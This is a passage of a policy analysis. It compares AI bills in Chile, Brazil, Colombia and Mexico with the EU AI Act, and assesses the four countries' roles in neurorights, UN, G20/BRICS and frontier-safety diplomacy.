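
### The bans and the high-risk lists

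The table compares Chile's 2024 bill, Brazil's Senate text and Colombia's lapsed bill with the EU Act. "Taken over" means the substance is the same, even if the wording differs.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Chile, 2024 bill | Brazil, Senate text | Colombia, PL 043/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Banned | Taken over, with an exception for therapy | Changed: the technique need not be subliminal | Changed: "may be classified" as critical risk |
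| Social scoring | Banned for companies and the state | Taken over | Changed: only the state, and only if unlawful or disproportionate | Changed: only the state |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Banned for police, with narrow exceptions | Changed: banned for everyone except police and prosecutors | Changed: broader police exceptions | Changed: critical risk without a judge's permission |
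| Predicting crime from someone's personality | Banned if based only on profiling | Left out | Taken over, but also listed as high-risk | Not in the top tier |
| Reading emotions | Banned at work and in education | Changed: also banned in criminal justice and border control | Changed: high-risk | Not in the top tier |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately for databases | Banned | Taken over | Left out | Not in the top tier |
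| Autonomous weapons | Military systems exempt | Defence systems exempt | New: banned | Not in the top tier |
| Credit scoring | High-risk | Left to a ministry's list | Removed from the list | High-risk only if the authority adds it |
| Who can add high-risk uses | European Commission | Science ministry | Sector regulators, coordinated by the data-protection authority | Science ministry |

Chile's list of bans follows a draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That draft would have banned emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, the same four areas as in the Chilean bill. Governments later negotiated the bans for policing and border control out of the EU Act. The exception for therapy with specific informed consent also comes from the Parliament's draft, as does the unusual expression "biometric-based data", which the draft defined. The Chilean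 bill uses the expression several times but does not include it in its 25 definitions, so a judge would have to consult the Parliament's draft to find out what it means.

Chile wrote its own exception for the police. The EU Act restricts police use of real-time facial recognition to certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a listed serious crime. The Chilean bill lets the police and prosecutors use it to prevent or investigate any crime or lesser offence. The bill therefore stops a shopping centre from identifying its visitors this way but places few limits on the state, which the EU ban was mainly meant to restrain. The version now in the Senate reportedly has a narrower exception.

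The principles in Article 4 of the Chilean bill also come from Europe. The first seven match, in the same order, the requirements that an EU expert group published in 2019, from human oversight to accountability. Chile added an eighth, consumer protection. In the EU Act the first seven appear only in the introductory recitals, which impose no duties, whereas the Chilean bill requires every operator to observe them. A principle such as respect for social and environmental well-being is too vague to be a good legal duty, because a company could not easily know when it had complied.

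Even the vocabulary of Brazil's bill shows copying. Brazilian law calls a human being a *pessoa natural*, and so does most of the bill. But the ban on crime prediction and two entries in the high-risk list, quoted in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), use *pessoa singular*, the term used in Portugal and in the official Portuguese versions of EU law.

One of these passages creates a contradiction over crime prediction. Article 13 bans systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime from personality or past conduct, much as the final EU Act does. Article 14, like the Commission's 2021 proposal, classifies crime prediction based on profiling as high-risk, which makes it legal under certain conditions. A police force that bought such a program could cite Article 14 to defend its use, while a defendant could challenge it under Article 13. The coalition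 wants to move all crime prediction based on profiling to the banned list, which would remove the contradiction.

Brazil's exceptions for facial recognition are also looser than Europe's. In the EU, police can use the technology to look for a suspect only if the crime is on a list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Brazilian police could use it to catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years, or to enforce a court's restrictive measures. The coalition says these exceptions do not specify what safeguards apply and would legalise much of what Brazilian police already do. It wants a complete ban on this use for public security, because false matches have led to innocent people being detained and affect Black Brazilians most.

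Colombia's government dropped its proposed ban on AI systems that threaten human rights. A summary by the ICT ministry (MinTIC), apparently of the version of the bill filed in May 2025, puts such systems in a prohibited tier. According to the science ministry's guide, Minciencias' *ABC del Proyecto de Ley*, the July version replaces that tier with prior review and "no advance prohibition". In Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate* (2025), the rapporteurs wrote that the bill's four tiers adopt the EU Act's standards, but later on the same page they praised the bill for not copying foreign models.

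Both statements are partly true. The explanatory text of the May version, Minciencias' *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), calls the EU Act an important reference but also surveys nine Latin American countries. It cites Chile's proposed copyright exception as an example of how to encourage AI development while respecting authors. However, none of the neighbouring countries had a general AI law in operation long enough to provide much evidence.

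### What the drafters added

The law firm Barbieri Advogados regards the chapter on the rights of affected people in Brazil's AI bill as the main departure from the EU Act, which mostly regulates the companies that make and use AI. The firm's comparison is useful, but it gives the wrong article numbers for Brazil's bans and high-risk uses and makes the chapter look more original than it is. Article 86 of the EU Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, and EU data-protection law lets them contest fully automated ones. Brazil's contribution was to put such rights together in the AI bill and apply some of them, such as the right to know that one is dealing with AI, to every AI system.

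The Brazilian bill's copyright section also combines rules similar to the EU's with a new duty to pay. EU law already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and it lets rights holders refuse some uses of their work. Brazilian artists campaigned for this section. A group led by the producer Paula Lavigne met Pacheco and the government's leader in Congress, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*.

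Other additions reflect local politics. Brazil's bill encourages public bodies to buy Brazilian AI systems, a provision that CGI.br welcomed. Colombia's bill would have required employers to plan for workers displaced by AI, and in its guide the ministry also promised systems accessible in the country's different languages. Chile's 2023 motion would have required every developer, supplier and user of AI to hold a certificate, renewable every five years, and anyone who developed or used a banned system could have gone to prison for at least five years. The government was right to abandon this scheme, because even a shop using a spam filter would have needed a certificate.

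### The EU postpones its own rules

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, after the Latin American drafters had copied it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the amending regulation, 2026/1744, to 8 July and its publication to 24 July. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028. The negotiators wanted the necessary technical standards and support measures to be in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

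The EU's amended AI Act keeps its risk-based approach and mainly changes deadlines and the powers of supervisors, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The EU also added bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as their starting date. Two years earlier, Brazil's Senate had voted for a narrower version of the second ban, covering only systems designed to generate such material. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since lawmakers in many countries were responding to the same abuse.

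Some Latin American critics have cited the delay in their arguments. In December 2025, Amunátegui and colleagues mentioned possible European postponements and argued that a long delay would be practically useless and would expose weaknesses in the Act's design. The Colombian senator Carlos Guevara complained about Europe's retreat in June 2026, when the EU institutions had agreed on the delay but had not formally adopted it. In remarks reported by T13, Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, objected to the European approach itself rather than the new dates. No similar argument by a Brazilian or Mexican legislator is known.

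Guevara overstated the retreat, but the delay is still a reason not to copy the high-risk rules in full. Chile's 2024 bill, for example, requires high-risk systems to keep records that meet recognised standards or "common specifications", another term from EU law. In Europe, standards bodies and the Commission write these. A Chilean company would have to wait for the unfinished European versions or for a ministry to write Chilean ones.

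### Chile looks to the United States and Singapore

Lincolao names the United States and Singapore as models, so their influence on Chile's substitute text is documented. It is less clear what Chile can copy from them, because the United States has no general federal AI law and Singapore relies largely on voluntary guidance. Japan's 2025 AI law is closer to what Lincolao proposes, because it is a framework for promoting AI and contains no fines.

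Corvalán describes the change as one from a preventive model to a more flexible one. The substitute is still based on foreign examples, but a government that wanted less regulation chose different ones. These examples are limited evidence for Chile, because investors have many reasons besides AI law to choose the United States or Singapore, including capital, skilled workers and computing power.

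### Pressure from Washington

On 15 July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose practices unfairly burden American commerce. Its subjects included ethanol and deforestation. The digital complaints were about orders to remove political posts, platforms' liability for what users publish, limits on sending personal data abroad, and favourable treatment of Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. The AI bill was not among the complaints in the opening notice.

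The investigation cannot explain why the Senate weakened the bill, because senators voted seven months before it began. It may have made deputies more cautious. But Brazil adopted its digital statute for children two months after the investigation began, and in early 2026 its authorities ordered X to stop Grok from producing sexualised images, so the government was still willing to regulate American companies. The deputies also had domestic reasons for delay. US pressure may have contributed to the delay, but there is no good evidence that it was a major cause.

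Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada imposes a more specific constraint. Article 19.16 prohibits a government from demanding a foreign company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling software in the country. A regulator may still demand code for a particular investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure.

If the AI authority in the Mexican Senate's draft had to certify an American hiring program before employers could use it, asking for the program's code at that stage would probably breach the agreement. The authority could instead test the program with invented applications and request the code later if the results suggested discrimination. Mexico can therefore pass an AI law under the agreement, but inspections would be easier to reconcile with it than permits.

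The agreement's first joint review was due on 1 July 2026. If all three governments confirm that they want to continue, the agreement runs for another 16 years. Otherwise, they review it every year, and it expires in 2036 unless they agree to extend it. Annual reviews would give Washington repeated opportunities to object to Mexican digital rules. But no Mexican legislator is known to have changed an AI proposal because of the review, and President Sheinbaum's fear of censorship accusations is a better-documented reason for caution.

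### Company lobbying

The evidence of lobbying is strongest in Brazil, but some of that lobbying was domestic. Brasil de Fato attributed a failed attempt to vote on the bill in committee to technology companies, resistance from the right and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), which represents Brazilian industry. A person quoted by Brasil de Fato said "information integrity" was removed in exchange for an agreement with the rapporteur's own political allies, who supported Jair Bolsonaro. Foreign companies wanted some of the same changes, so it is hard to know how much difference their lobbying made.

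In Chile, Amazon took part openly in the Chamber's consultation. Amunátegui and colleagues cite its objections that the categories of unacceptable and high risk were too broad and that the bill could contradict existing law. Deputies later shortened the bill considerably. Amazon may have influenced this, but the evidence is weak because Chilean academics and the country's transparency council had raised some of the same concerns.

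### Is borrowing a good idea?

Borrowing from foreign laws can let companies prepare once for several countries. Barbieri Advogados expects a compliance programme designed for the EU Act to meet most of the Brazilian bill's requirements. Judges and regulators could also consult European guidance when a term is unclear. Even Amunátegui and colleagues, who oppose the Chilean bill's design, count its alignment with international rules as an advantage.

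These savings go mainly to companies that operate in Europe. A firm that sells the same hiring program in Madrid and Santiago can reuse its risk assessment, but a start-up with customers only in Chile has to write one from scratch. Shared wording also creates less legal certainty than it seems to. Amunátegui and colleagues report the criticism that several of the bill's terms resemble EU law but have no counterpart in Chilean law.

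The objection about regulators is more serious. The EU added its AI rules to a system of data-protection authorities that had operated for decades, while Brazil's authority began operating in 2020 and imposed its first notable penalty in 2023. Barbieri Advogados warns that if enforcement of an AI law follows the same path, it might not become meaningful until 2030 or later. The firm also cites the authority's cases against Meta and World as signs that the authority is willing to act. Those cases suggest that it could move faster this time, but it would also have many more duties.

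FEDe Colombia's *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, a commentary on earlier bills, warned that heavy rules could burden a young industry in a country with few reported incidents. The concern about small developers is reasonable, but the low number of reports is weak evidence that incidents are rare, because companies have no general duty to report them. A Colombian who loses a job offer because of a biased program suffers the same harm whether the program came from Bogotá or California.

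Borrowing makes most sense for definitions and a short list of bans, where common wording helps companies and adds little work for regulators. The high-risk rules need more adaptation. Legislators could begin with a few uses that an existing authority understands, such as hiring and credit, and add others as that authority gains experience. They could also postpone the duties that depend on technical standards until those standards exist, as the EU has now done.

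## What have these countries contributed to international rules?

Chile has had its greatest international influence in neurotechnology, where other Latin American drafters have openly borrowed from its Senate. Its effect on US state laws and UNESCO's 2025 global recommendation is harder to establish, partly because the same campaigners worked in several countries. On AI, Brazil has used its turns as chair of the G20 and BRICS to argue for UN-led rules, and Chile began a series of regional ministerial meetings. The four countries have played only a small part in technical work on frontier AI safety.

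### Chile and the Inter-American principles

Chile's Law 21.383 was the first national constitutional amendment to protect brain activity, but other rules on the subject came earlier. In 2019 the OECD recommended that governments and companies safeguard personal brain data. Spain published a non-binding charter of digital rights with an article on neurotechnology in July 2021. A French law of August 2021 restricted brain imaging and let the government ban dangerous devices that alter brain activity. A later text that protects brain data may therefore not have been influenced by Chile. A citation, shared wording or the involvement of the same people would be better evidence of influence.

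The evidence is mixed on whether these countries contributed to the work of the Inter-American Juridical Committee, eleven jurists who advise the Organization of American States. The Committee issued a declaration on neurotechnology and human rights in August 2021, two months before Chile's amendment appeared in the official gazette, and ten principles in March 2023. Under the principles, states should treat neural data as sensitive, require express and informed consent, supervise the technology and give people an effective remedy. The principles are soft law, which guides states without binding them.

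Orias (2022), a Bolivian member of the committee, places this work in a series of soft-law texts from the UN and the region, and discusses the principles in relation to established rights. The jurists knew about the Chilean debate, the most prominent in the region, but did not wait for its result. They also differed from the Chilean senators on enhancing mental abilities. One principle favours limiting enhancement to therapy, whereas the senators' 2020 motion called for everyone to have equal access to it.

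### The Latin American Parliament's model law

Chile's influence is easiest to prove in the 2023 model law from the Latin American Parliament (Parlatino), an assembly of delegations from national parliaments. Countries may adopt, adapt or ignore the model law. Parlatino credits the Chilean Senate's studies and cites a December 2021 seminar broadcast by the Senate's television channel. Parlatino (2024), a document on a planned model law for AI, adds that the Chilean parliament supported the work on neurorights.

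Article 5 of the model law lists seven rights, and the first five are the ones in the Chilean senators' motion. They include equal access to cognitive augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias, which Chile's Congress had dropped from its amendment. Parlatino's model law therefore draws more on the senators' original proposal than on the text Chile adopted. It also draws on Argentina's constitution. Article 9 would give people a fast court action against threats to their mental privacy, and its wording closely follows Article 43 of that constitution.

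The model law has serious drafting faults. The seventh right protects people from any process that could interfere with their thinking without their informed consent, and it expressly includes hypnosis and suggestion, so it might cover even an advertising jingle. Article 7.11 allows brain imaging that reveals mental activity only with both the person's consent and a court order. The paragraph before it concerns evidence in trials, so the drafters may have been thinking of criminal suspects, but the article refers to "treatments". Read literally, it would require a hospital to get a court order before scanning a patient who had already consented.

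Colombian scholars have been the model law's most persistent critics. In *The Worrying Clauses of the Parlatino Neurorights Model Law* (2023), Borbón, Borbón and colleagues warned that its theoretical, conceptual and scientific basis might be seriously defective. *What a NeuroRights legislation should not look like* (2025), an article from the Universidad Externado de Colombia, repeated the criticism and questioned whether countries should use the model at all. Chilean doctors had raised similar fears about their Senate's neuroprotection bill, so Parlatino had some warning.

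In a later declaration, Parlatino (2025) said that the model law had begun to guide national legal systems. Alejandra Lagunes cited it in her 2024 Mexican bill, but that bill did not pass, and none of the four countries is known to have enacted the model. In *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos*, Aniballi (2025) contrasts Europe, which relies on data-protection and AI rules, with Latin America, which has put neurorights into constitutions, with Chile as the reference point. This overstates the contrast, because most of the region's constitutional proposals have not been adopted.

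### Neural data laws in the United States

Colorado added neural data to its consumer privacy law in April 2024, and California did the same that September. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws bind companies, so they are more useful to a headset buyer than most Latin American texts are.

Colorado's law covers information from measuring the nervous system only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. A firm that already knows its customer's name could argue that her concentration score falls outside the law. California's law has no such condition, but it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. It would probably cover a mood score calculated from brain signals but not one guessed from typing speed. Colorado requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, while California mainly lets consumers limit how companies use it.

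Chile is linked to the Colorado and California laws through Rafael Yuste's Neurorights Foundation, which campaigned for them. The foundation could show American legislators a real example in Chile, which probably helped. But both states added a category to an existing privacy statute rather than adopting Chile's legal approach. The deputy Carlos Gaguim had proposed a similar addition for Brazil in 2022, though there is no sign that American legislators knew of his bill.

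### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. A guide for UNESCO's national commissions calls it the first global standard-setting instrument in the field. The Recommendation is not legally binding. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it addresses companies and research organisations as well as states, and covers products from design to disposal.

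The Recommendation is far more detailed than Chile's amendment. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity and advises against non-therapeutic use on children. A Chilean worker whose employer made her wear an EEG headset would find more relevant guidance in it than in Chile's constitution, but she could not sue under the Recommendation.

UNESCO knew the Chilean example well and had published an article, cited by Parlatino, calling Chile a pioneer of neurorights. But it is difficult to show that Chile's example changed UNESCO's Recommendation. According to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, a reprint of UNESCO's announcement, the French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American professor Nita Farahany chaired the drafting group, which drew on more than 8,000 contributions. The process began in 2021, the year of Chile's amendment, so UNESCO was not simply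 reacting to a finished Chilean law.

The Recommendation also favours Chile's critics on one point, because it mainly explains how to honour existing human rights. The UN's special rapporteur on privacy, the Uruguayan lawyer Ana Brian Nougrères, took a similar approach in *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies* (2025), which set out a framework for neurodata based on the existing right to privacy. Chile and its allies helped put brain data on the international agenda, but they have not persuaded UN bodies that protecting it requires a list of new rights.

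### Brazil as chair of the G20 and BRICS

Brazil chaired the G20, a group of large economies, in 2024, which allowed it to set the agenda and lead the drafting. It wanted governments to discuss AI as a question of inequality and development, and it promoted "information integrity". Digital ministers accepted both themes at Maceió in September. At the leaders' summit in Rio in November, Brazil had to accept language that the United States could also sign. In their declaration, the leaders recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation, but "alongside other existing fora", and endorsed a pro-innovation approach to regulation.

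Brazil got the phrase "information integrity" into a G20 declaration, but its senators removed the same phrase from their AI bill that December. A government can get foreign ministers to accept a phrase more easily than its own legislature, because a G20 declaration does not directly affect businesses.

In 2025 Brazil chaired BRICS, a group of emerging powers that includes China, India and Russia. According to *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform* (Patrick), Brazil argued in its plan for the year that a few companies or countries should not control the development of AI. The leaders adopted a separate statement on AI in Rio on 6 July. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that the statement supports open-source AI, technology sharing and global governance under the UN. The main summit declaration (BRICS,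 2025) mentions the statement among the year's results.

This time the final text was close to what Brazil had asked for, but its partners were easier to convince. China already supported a central role for the UN, and cheap access to open models suits most members.

Brazilian groups outside government have tried to continue the work. *The São Paulo Charter on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from the think tank CEBRI, proposes a coordinated framework for Latin America. It came out of a seminar with officials, companies and academics. It is not a G20 document, although its subtitle mentions the G20 presidency.

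### The regional declarations

In October 2023, Chile's government, UNESCO and the development bank CAF held a ministerial summit in Santiago on the ethics of AI. About 20 countries from Latin America and the Caribbean approved a declaration and began working towards a regional council on AI. Ministers met again in Montevideo a year later to agree on a work plan.

At a meeting Colombia held in August 2024, ministers and senior officials from 17 countries, including Brazil, Chile and Colombia, signed the Cartagena Declaration, which builds on the Santiago summit. According to the OECD's policy database, the declaration commits the countries to cooperate on AI education, developing AI industries, and governance that respects human rights, sustainability and gender equity.

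These declarations created contacts between ministries but have had little visible effect on legislation. They did not produce a common definition of high-risk systems or a shared authority, and in the following years each congress worked mainly from European or OECD texts. Flavio Salazar Onfray, who was Chile's science minister in 2022, thinks the region has useful experience to offer in public health, digital government and data protection. But he argues in *La inteligencia artificial desde el Sur Global* (2026) that its voice will stay fragmented without stronger regional cooperation.

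The region has been more united on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, at a conference in Belén, Costa Rica, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty. They could agree partly because the demand was specific and none of them makes such weapons on a large scale. There was still no treaty in July 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the call for a ban.

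Mexico has produced fewer AI initiatives abroad than Brazil or Chile, but it took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention because it is an observer there. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Mexico is not known to have joined it.

### The UN panel and the Geneva meeting

In 2024 an advisory body set up by UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The body's members included the Brazilian lawyer Estela Aranha and the Mexican lawyer Jimena Viveros. That September all UN members committed to the two proposals in the Global Digital Compact, and in August 2025 the General Assembly settled the details.

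When the Global Dialogue on AI Governance was launched a month later, Brazil's deputy ambassador, Norberto Moretti, said it put into practice the BRICS leaders' belief in a central role for the UN. In the speech, published by Brazil's Ministério das Relações Exteriores, he gave BRICS a little too much credit, because the Compact came ten months before the BRICS statement and diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details. Brazil contributed by keeping up political support among developing countries while the United States was losing interest in UN-led rules.

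National governments have no seats on the scientific panel. Its 40 members come from every region but serve in a personal capacity, as Guterres stressed in his opening speech, transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. The panel's first report found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies, so a Colombian senator could use the panel's evidence in a debate but would have to decide for herself what law it supports.

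The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Moretti had asked the previous September for voluntary funding to help countries build their own AI capacity, and for rules that avoid new forms of dependence. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, proposed training, international standards, open data and a multilateral network of sandboxes for testing models, according to Zecchetto's *Las propuestas que expuso la ministra Lincolao para la gobernanza* (2026).

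Colombia and Mexico are not known to have made comparably specific proposals. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. Brazil, Chile and Colombia belong to the group, but Mexico left in 1994 when it joined the OECD.

The meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of convergence. One is a call for sustained investment and access to technology, which is close to Brazil's request, though no government promised a sum. Another is support for "inclusive and interoperable approaches", which could include Lincolao's standards. None of the four mentions her sandbox network.

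Brazil also influenced the debate through its long experience with internet governance. In 2024 its internet steering committee, CGI.br, organised a conference that produced guidelines for involving companies, civil society and technical experts in decisions. A panellist in Geneva said these should guide the design of every AI governance process, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The guidelines cover who takes part and how, so countries with opposite views on AI law can use them.

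### Frontier safety

A separate series of summits has addressed the most capable AI models. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments recognised that these models could cause "catastrophic" harm. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples of such risks included help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

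Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Bengio. Thirty countries nominated experts to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The nominees commented on drafts, but the writers decided the final content. The network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, connects government bodies that test models or develop methods for testing them.

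| Activity | Chile | Colombia | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Signed the Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Among the original signatories in Paris, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nominated an expert to the 2025 Safety Report | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Founding member of the institute network | No | No | No | No |

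Chile has been the most consistent of the four, signing all three texts, but signing did not lead to domestic rules. Chile and Mexico endorsed the work on thresholds in Seoul, but neither country's AI proposals are known to contain a threshold. Brazil did not sign the Seoul statement, though its bill has rules for such models. Its senators were following the EU's example more than any summit.

At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Brazilian officials focused instead on policies for AI in health care, education and public services, guided by social inclusion and digital sovereignty (Udaya News, *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty*, 2026). This is a reasonable priority for a country that uses frontier models but does not build them, though it gives Brazil less say in how developers test them.

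None of the four is known to have joined the institute network since it was founded. Money is only part of the reason, because Kenya, which is much poorer than any of them, was a founding member. Chile or Brazil could probably have joined by assigning a small team at a university or ministry to work with the other institutes.

### What gives these countries influence, and what limits it

Acting early worked for Chile because neurotechnology was new and had few competing laws. A single senator and a well-connected neurobiologist could put together a proposal that others then used as a starting point. No Latin American country had this advantage on AI, because the EU and the OECD had already published detailed texts by the time the region's congresses began drafting.

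Brazil set the agenda when it chaired a forum, but each term lasted only a year and every member had to accept the texts. Coalitions can bring a proposal the support of more countries. France invited Brazil to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, along with India, Kenya, South Korea and Egypt, which suggests that richer countries see Brazil as a useful link to the developing world.

Changes of government are the most obvious limit on these countries' contributions. Boric's ministers hosted the Santiago summit and promoted a bill based on European ideas. Under Kast, Chile joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in June 2026. Three weeks later, Brazil was among the 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation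 Organization*. The two memberships are legally compatible, but they make it harder for the region's two most active countries to present a common position.

The countries also lack specialists. A regional paper prepared for the Geneva meeting (Globethics, 2026) reports that training in the region produces more basic AI literacy than advanced expertise, and that few Latin Americans sit on the bodies that write technical standards. Those bodies decide how companies measure accuracy or bias, so a country with no engineers on them will often have to apply tests designed by others.

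Most of this diplomacy has arguably produced only words. The declarations are vague and non-binding, and the countries with the largest AI companies can ignore them. Senado Notícias reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set aside AI regulation when they met in late September 2026, less than three months after the Geneva session. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants in a private discussion of the summer's summits called the Geneva debate abstract and its next steps unclear.

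Others at the same discussion saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence the direction of global AI governance. Past experience also supports this hopeful view, because non-binding texts can later become law. The OECD's definition of an AI system is not binding, yet drafters in Chile and Brazil put versions of it into their bills. UNESCO's Recommendation could have the same effect on the next generation of neurotechnology laws, including in countries where lawmakers don't know about Chile's amendment.

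The sceptical reading fits the record on frontier models better, because the four countries have neither the companies nor the testing institutes. But they could still provide evidence that the existing institutes lack. Tanner and colleagues report that participants wanted more independent evaluation and more data on how people use AI. Brazil's data authority produced this kind of evidence when it tested Grok. Universities and regulators in the four countries could run similar tests in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, where safeguards designed mainly in English may work less well.

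The four governments can propose this at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, which the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair. A joint request for access to developers' incident reports would also be more useful than another declaration of principles, because the governments could later check whether they had received any reports.
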